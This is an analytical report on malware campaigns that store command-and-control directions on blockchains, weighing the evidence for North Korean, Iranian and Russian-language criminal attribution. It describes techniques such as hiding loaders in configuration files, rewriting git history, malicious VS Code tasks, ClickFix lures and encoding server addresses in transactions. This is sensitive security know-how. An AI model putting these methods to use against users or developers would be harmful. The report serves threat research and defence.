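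Hosting is weak evidence of the attackers' nationality in this case. In April 2025, Trend Micro linked ranges of Russian internet addresses to North Korean cybercrime, including some assigned to a company in Khasan, a mile from the North Korean border. An attack traced to one of these ranges could come from a Russian operator or from a North Korean connecting through Russia.

The use of a blockchain doesn't show who was behind the campaign either, since the criminals whom Magee and colleagues track also use one. After analyzing the malware, Ransom-ISAC leaned toward North Korea, mainly because of the choice of targets and the fake job offers, but criminals could copy both. Crystal Intelligence's *How we proved North Korea's blockchain malware campaign* (2025) acknowledges that the malware analysis left the question open.

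Google's report treats UNC5342 as North Korean from the start without setting out the evidence. *NICKEL ALLEY*, a short profile by the security company Sophos of the group behind the fake interviews, states that the group works on behalf of the North Korean government. These companies may have good evidence that they haven't published, such as data from their customers' machines. The code in the published analyses is consistent with their view but would not convince someone who doubted it.

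### The group's other names

The table gives the main names for the people behind the fake interviews, and the names that each company or catalogue treats as equivalent.

| Name | Who uses it | Equivalent names |
|---|---|---|
| UNC5342 | Google | None given, but Google connects it to the Contagious Interview campaign |
| Void Dokkaebi | Trend Micro | Famous Chollima |
| Famous Chollima | CrowdStrike | Void Dokkaebi, according to Trend Micro |
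| DeceptiveDevelopment | ESET | Contagious Interview, PurpleBravo and Tenacious Pungsan, according to MITRE ATT&CK |
| NICKEL ALLEY | Sophos | PurpleBravo, Tenacious Pungsan and Storm-1877 |

The link between UNC5342 and Void Dokkaebi has the strongest technical evidence. Google and Ransom-ISAC found the same wallet, and the loader Ransom-ISAC analyzed works like the one Trend Micro attributes to Void Dokkaebi. However, Trend Micro found two versions of the loader, which it told apart by a marker in the code, and Ransom-ISAC's sample has the rarer marker. Trend Micro thinks the rarer version could be a later stage of development or the work of a separate cluster within Void Dokkaebi. If it is a separate cluster, UNC5342 might correspond to only part of Void Dokkaebi.

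DeceptiveDevelopment is harder to connect to the blockchain operation. MITRE ATT&CK lists it as another name for Contagious Interview, and the fake recruiters behave in much the same way. But when Ransom-ISAC compared the blockchain operation's servers with those in an ESET report on DeceptiveDevelopment, it found no shared addresses, hosting companies or settings. Different teams may run the two sets of servers, or one team may be keeping them separate. The comparison covered only seven of ESET's addresses, so it can't rule out a connection.

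Catalogues differ on which names refer to the same group. MITRE ATT&CK does not list UNC5342, Void Dokkaebi or Famous Chollima among the names for Contagious Interview. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and the groups that use it, lists *UNC5342* separately from Contagious Interview, yet it files Ransom-ISAC's analysis of the three-chain route under JADESNOW, the malware in Google's report. By contrast, *PurpleBravo Attack Campaign* gives UNC5342, Famous Chollima, Void Dokkaebi and DeceptiveDevelopment as names for a single cluster.

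DomainTools' *DPRK Contagious Interview* (2026) classifies the campaign under Lazarus, a broader name that security companies have applied to many North Korean operations, including some that have nothing to do with fake interviews. An attack attributed to Lazarus could therefore be the work of a group other than UNC5342, and evidence about one may not apply to the other.

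## What repositories and payments show about targets and attribution

Malware analysis did not establish how far the North Korean campaign had spread or who ran it. In late March 2026, Trend Micro searched public code-hosting sites for traces of the malware, which partly showed how far it had spread. Crystal Intelligence and Ransom-ISAC had traced the funds behind the blockchain records in December 2025 to try to learn who paid for them.

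### The search for infected code

A repository is an online folder that holds a project's files and a history of every change to them. Trend Micro searched repositories for fragments left by the group's tools. It identified the loader that reads Tron, Aptos and BNB Smart Chain by a marker in the code, and found it in more than 750 repositories. Another 60 files contained the version with the rarer marker.

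The search also found 523 malicious task files, which make the code editor VS Code run a command as soon as a developer opens the project. Of these, 392 download malware from the internet, and 131 run a file inside the project that is disguised as a font or an image. At least 101 repositories contained a tool for altering a project's history.

Only the loader uses a blockchain. The task files get their malware from an ordinary web address or from the project itself, so they are evidence about the group but not about dead drops. The totals overlap because some repositories contained both a task file and the loader.

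A search for known markers misses versions nobody has analyzed yet. Attributing every match to this group also assumes that nobody else uses the code, but another criminal could copy the loader and make it read different transactions. Checking which blockchain addresses each copy reads would rule that out, but Trend Micro does not report doing this for all 750 repositories.

### How one developer's infection reaches others

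The task files can spread without further work by the attackers. When a job candidate downloads the interview project, opens it in VS Code and confirms that they trust it, the task installs the malware. If the candidate later publishes the project or reuses parts of it, the task file is usually included, because it sits in a folder that file explorers hide by default and that developers seldom exclude from what they publish. Anyone who opens the new repository in VS Code gets the same trust prompt.

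The loader spreads differently, because the attackers insert it themselves. Once they control a developer's computer, they add it to the end of a configuration file in the developer's projects, after enough blank space to push it off the edge of the screen. They then use the history-altering tool to fold the addition into the developer's latest change, keeping the original author, date and message, and overwrite the public copy. A colleague who checks the history sees nothing unusual. The loader runs when someone builds the project, whichever editor they use.

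Trend Micro compares this to a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The comparison fits the task files better than the loader, but even a task file needs a person to accept the prompt each time.

The risk grows when the infected developer can change code that many other people use. Trend Micro found traces in at least five repositories of DataStax, a database company. The attackers had compromised these repositories between 31 January and 3 February 2026, and the repositories are now clean. On 2 March, the attackers overwrote four repositories of Neutralinojs, a free toolkit for building desktop applications, in a single automated burst and backdated the changes by 5 to 35 days. A team called OpenSourceMalware found and fixed the problem three days later.

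Neutralinojs had 8,400 GitHub stars (bookmarks) and 495 forks (copies that other developers make to work on). Those figures measure the project's popularity, not its downloads during the three days. Trend Micro reports no infections among users of either organization's code. It couldn't confirm how the attackers got in, but its findings are consistent with a contributor having fallen for a fake interview.

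### From repositories to victims

The 750 repositories could belong to far fewer than 750 victims, because one infected developer may own several and the attackers set up some themselves as bait. Trend Micro could not always tell the victims' repositories from the attackers'.

The 101 repositories with the history-altering tool are better evidence of real victims. The attackers run the tool on the developer's machine, so Trend Micro treats each copy as direct evidence that the attackers had remote access. The number of compromised developers may still be lower than 101, because one developer can own several repositories and anyone who copied one of these repositories would have copied the tool with it.

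Other gaps could make the estimate too low. The search could not reach private repositories, where companies keep most of their code, and it missed any that their owners had already cleaned. Finding an infected repository also does not show whether anyone ran the code or lost money.

Police figures from September 2026 are a more direct count of victims. Agencies in Japan, the United States, Australia and Germany issued a joint advisory about WaterPlum, another name for the group behind Contagious Interview. *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries* (Greig, 2026) reports that the group infected at least 30,000 devices between December 2025 and July 2026 and stole funds or credentials from about 7,000 cryptocurrency wallets. *International security agencies warn about North Korean hackers exploiting job seekers* (Starks, 2026) puts the money that reached North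 Korea at nearly $11 million.

That is roughly $1,500 per wallet. The average loss per emptied wallet would be higher if the thieves took only credentials from some wallets.

Trend Micro ran its search in the middle of the period the advisory covers, but the two counts can't be combined because the police counted devices infected with any of the group's malware, however it arrived. Neither Greig nor Starks mentions malware that gets code or directions from a blockchain, so the share of the 30,000 infections that involved a dead drop is unknown.

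### Why the group targets developers

According to Trend Micro, the group looks for developers who have cryptocurrency wallet credentials, signing keys and access to their employers' build systems. A signing key is a secret used to approve cryptocurrency transfers or certify that software comes from its real publisher. A build system turns source code into finished software and often delivers it to customers. An attacker who controls a build system can add malicious code to an official release and may also find passwords to the company's servers.

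Access to an infected device can be worth far more than the $1,500 in a typical victim's wallet. Greig writes that the hackers kept this access in the hope that another technology company would hire the victims, who would then bring the infection with them. At least one blockchain company has confirmed that a version of this tactic led to a damaging theft. Job seekers are useful targets because many of them will soon have a new employer's credentials on their machines.

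North Korea sends out IT workers who take remote jobs under false names to earn money for the regime. Some of them have applied for jobs with identity documents stolen from the group's victims, and the advisory says that some WaterPlum hackers are IT workers of this kind.

The group mainly targets web designers, engineers and cryptocurrency specialists, whom it contacts through social media, gig-work sites and freelance portals. It often impersonates AI or cryptocurrency companies. Starks lists Japan, the United States and Europe among the places where it looks for victims. Japan's prominence may partly reflect the role of Japanese police in the investigation. *北朝鮮サイバー攻撃グループ「WaterPlum」(ウォータープラム)及び北朝鮮IT労働者に関する我が国、米国、豪州及びドイツによるパブリック・アトリビューションについて* (2026), a notice from Japan's National Police Agency, credits the findings to information from private companies and investigations by Japanese police.

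### Tracing the fees

Ransom-ISAC published a report on 8 December 2025 in which two Crystal Intelligence analysts traced the operators' fees, starting with two Tron addresses from which the loader reads its pointers.

Both addresses had received the coins for their fees from the same Tron wallet. The analysts traced that wallet's other payments to a third address with pointers. Together, the three addresses held the 52 pointers that lead to one wallet on BNB Smart Chain.

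The analysts then traced the funding of that BNB Smart Chain wallet to an address that had also sent money, through a bridge, to the fee wallet on Tron. A bridge is a service that takes coins on one blockchain and pays out their equivalent on another.

This part of the trace is solid. The fee wallet paid the addresses that held the pointers, and it got its Tron coins from only two places, a swap service and a bridge. A shared source of money can mislead if it is an exchange, which pays out to thousands of unrelated customers. Even without the payments, the pointers would connect the two blockchains because they all lead to the same wallet.

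The link to North Korea depends on a different transfer. The fee wallet received 1,012 USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the US dollar, from an instant swap service and almost immediately sent it over a bridge to another wallet on BNB Smart Chain. That second wallet had received more than 25,000 USDT between October 2024 and April 2025. The analysts followed the money from there through more bridges and found "exposure" to several addresses that investigators had linked to North Korean thefts. Crystal Intelligence says these included addresses from the theft at the exchange Bybit, then the largest cryptocurrency theft on record.

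### Where the trace could fail

The transfer of 1,012 USDT between the two wallets does not show that the same people controlled both. The receiving wallet could belong to a broker who exchanges coins for many clients. Most of the pointer activity began in June 2025, after the period when the wallet received its 25,000 USDT, so much of that money may be unrelated to the malware.

In blockchain analysis, "exposure" can mean a direct payment or a connection through many intermediate addresses. Ransom-ISAC gives neither the number of steps nor the amount of money that reached the theft addresses. A large payment after one step would be strong evidence, but almost anyone could be connected to those addresses by a few dollars moved through ten steps.

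Shared services can make strangers appear connected. Crystal Intelligence published a chart of $81,515 in funds, 83.7% of which went to liquidity pools, shared reserves of cryptocurrency that anybody can trade against. Using the same pool does not establish a relationship between two people. An analyst can often follow a trade through a pool because the coins entering and leaving appear in the same transaction. Funds are harder to follow through instant swap services, which may pay out from their own funds and keep private the records that match customers to payments.

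A shared laundering broker is a more serious problem for the argument. If the malware operators and the Bybit thieves hired the same broker, their money could end up together even if the two groups had never dealt with each other. This would still suggest that the operators had ties to networks that serve North Korea, but not show that both groups worked for the same government.

Crystal Intelligence says it proved the attribution by following the money "backward" to the source of the fees. That search ended at a cryptocurrency exchange, with a transaction from 2021. The trace to the thefts also followed the operators' money forward, to where it went next. The analysts did not show that stolen money had paid for the malware.

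A second trail led to suspected money launderers. One of the pointer addresses had sent a transaction with a placeholder message to a privately held address, which had dealt with Huione, Xinbi Guarantee and BlackU. Ransom-ISAC calls these known hubs for North Korean funds. But Huione and Xinbi Guarantee have also served many online scammers, so dealing with them does not show that the address's owner is North Korean. It is also unclear whether the operators controlled that address, since this group has often sent its data to burn addresses.

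Crystal Intelligence also takes the use of wallets that had lain unused since 2021 as a sign of "strategic nation-state planning". Ransom-ISAC suggests more cautiously that the operators may have wanted to hide who owned the addresses. A simpler possibility is that these were old wallets whose keys the operators had stolen.

The remaining evidence came from outside the blockchain. Ransom-ISAC cites unnamed "collateral sources" who said someone had accessed one of the wallets from an internet address in Vladivostok. The address belongs to TransTeleCom, a Russian company that began providing North Korea with an internet connection in 2017. The access is consistent with a North Korean operator, but TransTeleCom also has many Russian customers, and outsiders can't check the claim without knowing the source. Both reports also place the address at or beside the former US consulate, but such lookups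 are seldom accurate to a single building.

The case is therefore weaker than Crystal Intelligence made it sound nine days after the analysts' report. Its marketing team wrote of a "smoking gun" and "direct financial relationships", while the analysts had described money that reached the theft addresses only after crossing several bridges. The two accounts also differ on whether the group used mixers, services that combine many people's coins to hide who sent what. Ransom-ISAC found none, but Crystal Intelligence's chart shows 1.9% of the funds, about $1,550, going to one.

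The payment evidence is more convincing because Google had already attributed a contract owned by the same BNB Smart Chain wallet to UNC5342, apparently without relying on these payments. If the attribution and the payment tracing are both right, the connections to North Korean thefts are unsurprising.

An address connected with the operation had sent deposits to exchanges in South Korea. These exchanges hold records of their customers' identities, so police could ask them who owns the account. The owner may not have been involved, since the analysts saw nothing suspicious in the address's other transactions.

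### Who attributed the activity first

Several organizations had tied these blockchain records to North Korea before Chainalysis published its count.

| Date | Who | What they attributed | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Google | A contract on BNB Smart Chain and transactions on Ethereum | UNC5342 |
| 8 December 2025 | Ransom-ISAC | Pointers on Tron and the wallet behind the programs on BNB Smart Chain | "DPRK related entities" |
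| 17 December 2025 | Crystal Intelligence | The same operation | North Korean state operators |
| April 2026 | Trend Micro | The loader that reads Tron, Aptos and BNB Smart Chain | Void Dokkaebi, also called Famous Chollima |
| 17 September 2026 | Chainalysis | Activity on the same three blockchains | UNC5342 |
| 18 September 2026 | Japan, the United States, Australia and Germany | The Contagious Interview campaign | A bureau of North Korea's Munitions Industry Department |

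Ransom-ISAC and Crystal Intelligence attributed the three-chain route to North Korea nine months before the September report, and Trend Micro named a specific group in April. Coverage of the September report credits Chainalysis with linking "previously unattributed" activity on these blockchains to UNC5342, but that description is wrong for the route in general.

The statement could be true in the narrower sense that Chainalysis may have been the first to apply the label UNC5342 to activity on all three blockchains. Google's report covered BNB Smart Chain and Ethereum, and the later reports on Tron and Aptos used other names for the group. Applying the label would add little, because the shared wallet was public by December 2025.

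Chainalysis may also have found wallets that nobody had reported. Comparing its addresses with the list Ransom-ISAC published would show whether it did. Chainalysis's September report was more clearly new in measuring the growth in malicious writes and the share it attributed to states.

The governments' advisory, published a day later, places WaterPlum under the 313 General Bureau of the Munitions Industry Department, which answers to the Central Committee of North Korea's ruling party. Security companies had linked the group to the North Korean government, but the analyses of its blockchain operation had not identified the office in charge.

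The advisory also draws on evidence that blockchain analysts do not have. Japanese police dismantled a laptop farm, a set of computers that a local accomplice runs so that a worker abroad appears to be in the country. According to the advisory, WaterPlum hackers and North Korean IT workers had used the same internet addresses to access laptop farms and to apply for jobs at a Japanese cryptocurrency exchange. Shared addresses can mislead if many unrelated people connect through the same service, but that is less likely here because the two groups' activities also overlapped.

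The advisory attributes the campaign as a whole, so how far that attribution applies to the blockchain records depends on the link between Contagious Interview and UNC5342. *PurpleBravo Attack Campaign* treats WaterPlum and UNC5342 as one cluster, and the malware supports that link. Japanese police found versions of INVISIBLEFERRET on victims' devices, and Google had recovered the same backdoor from the group's Ethereum transactions.

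## The case for an Iranian link to malware directions on Bitcoin

The Iranian operation that Chainalysis reported puts much less data on the blockchain than the North Korean one, and its attribution is less certain. According to Chainalysis, the operators send payments to a Bitcoin address historically associated with Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator. The transactions carry encoded directions to a command-and-control server. The company describes the operators as a suspected group linked to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence.

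### How a stranger's address becomes a meeting point

A single Bitcoin transaction can pay a tiny sum to the famous address in one part and hold a short string of data in another. The recipient doesn't have to approve the payment or do anything to receive it. Because the ledger is public, anyone can list every payment an address has received.

The malware therefore needs only a decoding routine and the address, which is public and permanent. Like Glupteba, it looks up the address's transactions and decodes the attached data, but it must first separate the operators' payments from those sent by strangers.

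Using someone else's address lets the operators pay from a new wallet each time, and infected devices will still find the message. If the malware watched the operators' own wallet, investigators who examined the malware would learn which wallet to trace. Blocking the famous address would also be awkward, because many people look it up out of curiosity.

To redirect every infected device to a new server, the operators send one new payment that encodes the server's location. The old payments stay on the ledger, so the malware needs a rule for choosing which payment to follow, most likely the latest.

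### The likely malware family

The closest match in published research is Tornado, a program used by the Iranian espionage group Infy, also called Prince of Persia. In February 2026, the security company SafeBreach described how version 51 of Tornado finds its servers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the malware generates some domain names with a formula and decodes others from blockchain data. *Iran's APTs and the U.S. Enterprise in 2026*, by the threat intelligence company KELA (2026), reports that this data comes from Bitcoin transactions, including the note field that Glupteba used in 2019.

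This identification is an inference. The blockchain, the purpose of the data and the suspected country all match, but neither account mentions Nakamoto's address. If the inference is right, SafeBreach's research is probably the main earlier work behind the attribution, since it appeared seven months before Chainalysis published.

Tomer Bar, who led the SafeBreach research, assumed that the group wanted to choose new domain names without releasing a new version of Tornado. Decoding also stops defenders from predicting the names, the first option listed in Taniguchi and Doerr's *How Did the Adversaries Abusing Bitcoin Blockchain Evade Our Takeover*.

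The link to the ministry is the weakest part of the match. KELA considers Infy state-directed but writes that "no specific service has been publicly attributed". Chainalysis may have evidence about the ministry that other companies lack, or it may be describing a different group. MuddyWater, another Iranian group, has been publicly linked to the ministry and has used blockchain malware, but that malware reads Ethereum rather than Bitcoin.

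### What the malware and the decoding method show

Chainalysis bases its attribution on the malware family, the decoding method, timing and server infrastructure, as well as blockchain activity. The payments alone would reveal little about who sent them.

The malware family is good evidence if only one group uses it. Tornado builds on the code of Infy's older programs, Foudre and Tonnerre, and the published accounts describe all three as the group's own tools, not as products for sale. Others could still get the code through a leak or a private sale, but sharing within Iran is more likely. KELA sees signs that state-aligned Iranian groups share tools and infrastructure, and SafeBreach found what it called a "weaker potential correlation" between Infy and Charming Kitten, a group that security companies generally link to the Revolutionary Guards and not to the ministry. Code shared this way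 would still point to Iran, but not to a particular agency.

The use of Bitcoin, or even of Nakamoto's address, is weak evidence of the operators' nationality. *Pony's C&C servers hidden inside the Bitcoin blockchain* (Eisenkraft and Olshtein, 2019) described banking malware that found its servers through Bitcoin transactions and mainly targeted Russian speakers. The Hacker News (2022) reported on Orchard, a botnet that generated domain names from the transaction information of Nakamoto's account. Orchard used that information as a source of unpredictable numbers, whereas the operators in the Chainalysis case put their own message there. Still, anyone looking for a Bitcoin address that will always be available could think of Nakamoto's.

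The decoding routine is more distinctive. If the routine in a Tornado sample decodes a particular payment into the name of a working Tornado server, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. It would link the payment to the malware, but not to a government.

Anyone can pay the famous address, so a researcher or rival who worked out the routine could post false directions. An analyst would therefore need to check who ran the server a payment pointed to. According to KELA, Infy added digital signature checks elsewhere in its system to lock researchers out after they exposed its servers in late 2025. Such a check would prevent an outsider from giving orders to infected devices, even if the outsider managed to lure them to a false server.

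### Activity during Iran's internet blackout

On 8 January 2026, the Iranian authorities shut down the country's internet in response to protests. Infy stopped maintaining its servers the same day, for the first time since SafeBreach began monitoring them. It was setting up new servers by 26 January, a day before the government relaxed the restrictions. The Hacker News calls this concrete evidence of state sponsorship, and KELA finds it hard to explain without coordination with the state.

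The stop mainly shows that the operators work in Iran or depend on a connection there. A criminal in Tehran would also have gone offline that day. The restart is stronger evidence of government ties, because the operators seem to have been back online before the public was. But if the authorities restored service in stages, a company or university might also have regained access a day early.

Bar took the pause to mean that even government-affiliated units had lacked the ability or motivation to operate inside Iran. But *The CyberThreat Report* (2026), from another security company, Trellix, records a 14% increase in Iranian cyber activity in January and suggests that operations continued through government-approved channels. If so, Infy either had no access to those channels or had no use for them, perhaps because many of its targets in Iran were offline. However, Trellix counts detections,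 and malware already on a victim's computer can trigger a detection while its operators are disconnected.

Infy has also gone quiet during wars. KELA describes a gap of about four months in Infy's theft of files around the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel. Bar lost track of the group again after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, while Trellix recorded a 37% rise in Iranian activity that March. These pauses fit a group that works from Iran and takes its priorities from the government, but power cuts or staff fleeing the bombing could have caused the same pauses.

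An incident from 2016 is better evidence of state support. Unit 42 took control of several of Infy's server domains, which cut the group off from its victims. According to KELA, the Telecommunication Company of Iran then blocked and redirected traffic in a way that protected the group. Ordinary criminals could hardly have arranged that, but the government might have had another motive, such as keeping a foreign company from receiving data from infected Iranian computers. The incident also came nearly a decade before Tornado, so it is relevant to the Bitcoin payments only if the same group is still developing the malware.

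### Servers and shared hosting

Server evidence is strongest when a group controls something that others can't easily use. *Prince of Persia* (Fadda, 2026) reports that the company Whisper Security mapped 58 domains that Infy had registered but not yet pointed at any server. The group runs its own name servers, the machines that translate its domain names into internet addresses. If a new domain relies on one of them, the same people very probably control both. These unused domains would also suit the Bitcoin technique, because one payment could direct infected devices to any of them.

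The group's choice of hosting has become a less useful clue. In October 2026, Semperis (2026), the security company where Bar now works, announced that he had found Infy's servers in the United States. gHale (2026) explains in *Iranian-backed APT C2 in U.S* that the group used to rent virtual private servers in Europe, which gave it machines largely to itself. It has since moved to shared hosting, where its control panels sit beside harmless websites and other attackers' servers, and has begun placing new infrastructure behind Cloudflare. As a result, two domains with the same IP address may be otherwise unrelated.

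*Iranian Hacking Group Found Hosting C2 Infrastructure in the US* (Palmer, 2026) reports that information inside the Tornado malware led the researchers to the American hosting company. This connects the servers to the malware directly, so Bar did not have to rely on shared addresses. gHale dates the discovery to August 2026, but Semperis published it only in October, a month after the Chainalysis report, so Chainalysis probably did not rely on it.

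Much of the recent evidence comes from Bar, who has tracked Infy for ten years and led the research at SafeBreach before moving to Semperis. KELA's account of the blackout repeats his findings, so the reports from these companies are not independent of one another. Whisper Security's map of the domains is a useful separate check, but it covers the servers and does not identify who runs them.

Infy's operators also know that researchers are watching. SafeBreach obtained all the messages in a private Telegram group the operators used, including a ZIP file containing a program that steals information. KELA believes the operators had disguised the file as a victim's data to infect the researchers. Operators who do that could also plant false clues. The Telegram group's Persian name, for instance, would be easy to fake.

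The evidence makes Iran the most likely origin of Tornado, and state direction is more likely than not. But the case for the Ministry of Intelligence's involvement is weak, and would be stronger if Chainalysis published the payments alongside the malware that decodes them.

### "Suspected" in the text and in the headlines

채 uses the word "suspected" in the body of the article, but its headline refers to North Korean and Iranian malware without it. The Chainalysis and Tom's Hardware headlines also omit the word, and the summary of the Chainalysis report refers to Iranian state operators. This wording makes the two attributions look equally firm. Four governments have named the North Korean office behind the fake interviews, while one company suspects that the Bitcoin payments are linked to an Iranian ministry.

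The headlines also don't show how much of the activity is Iranian, because Chainalysis combines Iran with North Korea in its two-thirds share for the second quarter of 2026. Researchers had publicly identified no Infy activity between March and August. If the Bitcoin operation belongs to Infy, Iran may have contributed very little to that quarter's activity, unless the group was posting payments while it built its new servers.

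### Infy's targets

Infy spies on people, whereas the North Korean group mainly steals money. Palmer lists Iranian dissidents and organizations in the United States, Europe and the Middle East among Infy's targets. Infy's malware can copy documents, take screenshots and record sound through the infected device.

The first known copies of Tornado 51 were uploaded from Germany and India in mid-December 2025 to VirusTotal, a site that checks files for malware. They were inside archives built to exploit a flaw in the compression program WinRAR. The two countries may have been targets, but a researcher or a company's security team could also have made the uploads. None of these accounts names a victim of the Bitcoin technique.

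More is known about victims of the group's older programs. The Hacker News (2025) lists victims in Iran, Iraq, Turkey, India, Canada and Europe. KELA counts at least 46 victims in more than 20 countries and ranks the United States first outside Iran with 22, followed by Russia with 21 and Germany with 18. Those three figures add up to 61, so they can't all count separate victims if the total is 46. The total could still be right if some figures count infections and others count victims, but the ranking is unreliable.

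Researchers took these figures from servers that Infy was using in late 2025. The group has since rewritten its server software to replace each victim's internet address with zeros, which will make Tornado infections harder to count.

gHale writes that Infy uses "blockchain-based exfiltration", which would mean sending stolen data through a blockchain. SafeBreach's description contradicts this. Tornado sends data over an ordinary web connection or through Telegram, and the blockchain only supplies the names of servers.

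### MuddyWater and rented malware on Ethereum

MuddyWater is the clearer example of a ministry-linked group with access to blockchain malware. SecuriTricks' *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026), a summary of research from March 2026, links the group to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security and reports that it used Ethereum smart contracts to communicate with infected machines. The group targeted organizations in Israel, Jordan, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates, Portugal and the United States, but the summary doesn't identify which of them it attacked with blockchain malware.

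The same month, eSentire (2026) examined publicly accessible files on a web server attributed to MuddyWater. One file installed Tsundere, a botnet that reads its server addresses from an Ethereum contract. eSentire suspects that Tsundere is a Russian product for rent, partly because it shuts down on computers in former Soviet countries. Russian-speaking criminals often build in such a check to avoid trouble with the police at home.

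JUMPSEC, another security company, found a second program that gets its server's address from Ethereum contracts, called ChainShell. The program was on a misconfigured server that also held code with Persian comments and a list of Israeli internet addresses. JUMPSEC has high confidence that MuddyWater used at least two versions of CastleRAT, a remote-control program from a Russian-speaking criminal supplier, against Israeli targets. It has only moderate confidence that the group deployed the supplier's JavaScript programs, which appear to include ChainShell. JUMPSEC nevertheless calls the evidence linking MuddyWater to the supplier "conclusive" in its announcement.

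VPNCentral's *DinDoor and ChainShell tie MuddyWater to Russian malware-as-a-service infrastructure* reports JUMPSEC's argument that the Iranians were customers of the service and did not write the malware. Another customer could run the same program against different targets. SC Media's *MuddyWater pays for Russian CastleRAT malware* notes that the attribution did not rest on the malware alone. The Persian comments and Israeli addresses help identify this customer, but all of this evidence comes from servers the operators left exposed, and the three investigations may have examined some of the same files.

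Renting also makes it harder to count malicious writes by group. If the supplier maintains the Ethereum contract, its staff may sign and pay for the updates that direct an Iranian operation. Chainalysis could reasonably assign such a write to either the Iranian customer or the Russian-speaking supplier, and the choice would change the state-linked share of writes.

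## Russian-language groups that rent out blockchain infrastructure

The "Russia-linked groups" in the Tom's Hardware headline are Russian-language criminals who, according to 채, rent out malware and its infrastructure, a business known as malware-as-a-service. The customers' malware finds its servers through smart contracts on Polygon, a blockchain with very low fees that runs Ethereum-style programs. Neither 채 nor the security companies that have studied similar services report any tie between these criminals and the Russian state.

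### One wallet with many contracts

Chainalysis found a single wallet that managed separate resolver contracts for different customers or campaigns. If a hosting company shuts down one customer's server, only that customer's contract needs a new address. However, the shared wallet publicly links all the contracts, which is a drawback for the criminals.

Chainalysis also connected related addresses to fraudulent cryptocurrency tokens and to clipboard hijacking. A clipboard hijacker, or clipper, is malware that detects when a victim copies a wallet address and replaces it with the thief's. Wallet addresses are long, so people paste them and often don't check them before sending money. The connection suggests that someone around the service ran such schemes, but it could have been the supplier or a customer.

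채 does not name the service. The description closely matches the products of a seller who uses the name LenAI, although other suppliers may work the same way.

### What LenAI sells

LenAI has advertised two products that use Polygon contracts. Aeternum is a botnet loader, a program that stays on an infected computer and installs whatever its operator chooses. ErrTraffic gets malware onto computers through hacked websites. The table combines the Aeternum prices reported by The Hacker News (2026) with the ErrTraffic prices in *Err-Hiding and Seek*, an analysis by the security company LevelBlue.

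| Product | What the customer gets | Asking price |
|---|---|---|
| Aeternum | Control panel and one configured copy of the malware | $200 |
| Aeternum | Full source code with updates | $4,000 |
| Aeternum | The whole project, with resale rights, for a single buyer | $10,000 |
| ErrTraffic | 30 days' rental | $380 |
| ErrTraffic | Six months' rental | $1,800 |
| ErrTraffic | Full source code | $3,000 |
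| ErrTraffic | Full source code with updates and lifetime support | $4,500 |

Beardslee (2026), in *EtherHiding Meets ClickFix in the ErrTraffic MaaS Framework*, reports that the price of renting ErrTraffic for a month rose from $300 to $380, and the price of its source code from $1,500 to $3,000. LenAI limits the number of rental places and makes customers queue for them, to avoid attracting too many researchers at once. Meanwhile, LenAI tried to sell Aeternum, citing a lack of time and another project, which may have been ErrTraffic.

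An Aeternum operator chooses a contract and a command in a web-based panel. According to the seller, infected computers receive the command within two or three minutes. Qrator Labs' *Exploring Aeternum C2* (2026) puts the cost at $1 for 100 to 150 commands. Each command therefore costs a cent or less, which is less than a hundredth of the average cost of updating the North Korean contract on BNB Smart Chain.

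Unit 42 analyzed samples of Aeternum and found that it uses several traditional servers. Qrator Labs writes that it involves none, but worked from the seller's documentation and screenshots. The commands Unit 42 decoded were links to a file on GitHub and a page on the text-sharing site Pastebin, and the malware sent the data it collected to Telegram or an ordinary server. GitHub and Pastebin can delete such files, although the operators can then post a link to a new one.

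One of Unit 42's samples installed a remote-control program and a cryptocurrency miner, which uses the victim's computer to earn coins for the attacker. Another sample was disguised as an installer for the database tool DBeaver and searched for more than 55 cryptocurrency wallets that run as browser extensions. Unit 42 had recorded over 29,000 detections by 4 June 2026, though one infected computer can trigger many detections.

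ErrTraffic did not use a blockchain at first. Trinity Cyber, another security company, dates the change to 1 February 2026, when LenAI announced that the product would find its servers through Polygon contracts. As with ClearFake, customers can now point all of their hacked websites to a new server with a single update.

Most of the hacked websites run on WordPress. When someone visits one, the script gets the current server address from the contract and loads a fake error message or human-verification page. The page copies a command to the visitor's clipboard and gives instructions for running it, a trick known as ClickFix. Security software has trouble recognizing the attack because the visitor seems to be running the command deliberately. CyberInsider reports that in test campaigns nearly 60% of people who interacted with the fake page ran the malware. The share of all visitors who ran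 it would be lower.

### Durable infrastructure for less skilled criminals

Without a supplier, an attacker would have to write the smart contract and the website script and run servers that screen out researchers, whereas an ErrTraffic customer needs $380 and some malware to deliver. Trinity Cyber notes that the product has made ClickFix available to people with little coding skill. According to 채, Chainalysis thinks that small, unskilled attackers can now rent infrastructure comparable to that of state-linked groups. Renting can therefore spread the technique whether or not AI models also lower the skill required.

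Chainalysis's comparison is fair for the resolver, because a contract on Polygon is about as hard to delete as the one the North Korean group uses on BNB Smart Chain. But the rental doesn't include convincing fake recruiters or custom-built backdoors.

Customers can rent some of the other parts elsewhere. Vega describes campaigns that combined ErrTraffic with Cruciferra, a service advertised since November 2025 for running malware and evading security software. The customers supplied the final program, a password stealer called Remus.

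Much of the malware that ErrTraffic delivers steals passwords, which attackers can use to hack more websites for the next round of infections. Beardslee describes one hacked site where the attackers had almost certainly used an administrator's password stolen by earlier malware. Another site's administrator password had been in a database of leaked credentials for eight months.

Criminals were renting out services of this kind before LenAI. In 2025, Check Point Research described Inferno Drainer, a rented service for emptying cryptocurrency wallets that stored encrypted server addresses on a blockchain. Its customers also installed proxy servers, which relayed traffic and made the supplier's servers very hard to trace. Qrator Labs, however, describes Aeternum as apparently the first commercial product to use a blockchain for command and control.

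### Who is responsible for a rented attack

The security company Sekoia divided ErrTraffic activity into two clusters and, CircleID reports, thought different, unnamed actors were behind them. Beardslee writes that one cluster, "Analytics", appears to belong to a single operator who bought the source code. It uses one contract and delivers only Vidar, another password stealer. The other cluster, "Beer", looks like the rental business, with a separate contract and server for each customer. Customers upload their own malware, which has included Vidar, Stealc and SmokeLoader, so an investigator can't identify the cluster just by finding Vidar on a victim's computer.

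The Analytics operator changes the server address about once a day. If Chainalysis tracks this contract, this one criminal makes about one in eleven of the 11.1 malicious writes that Chainalysis counts per day. If North Korea and Iran make two-thirds of those writes, everyone else makes 3.7 a day, and this operator would account for more than a quarter of them.

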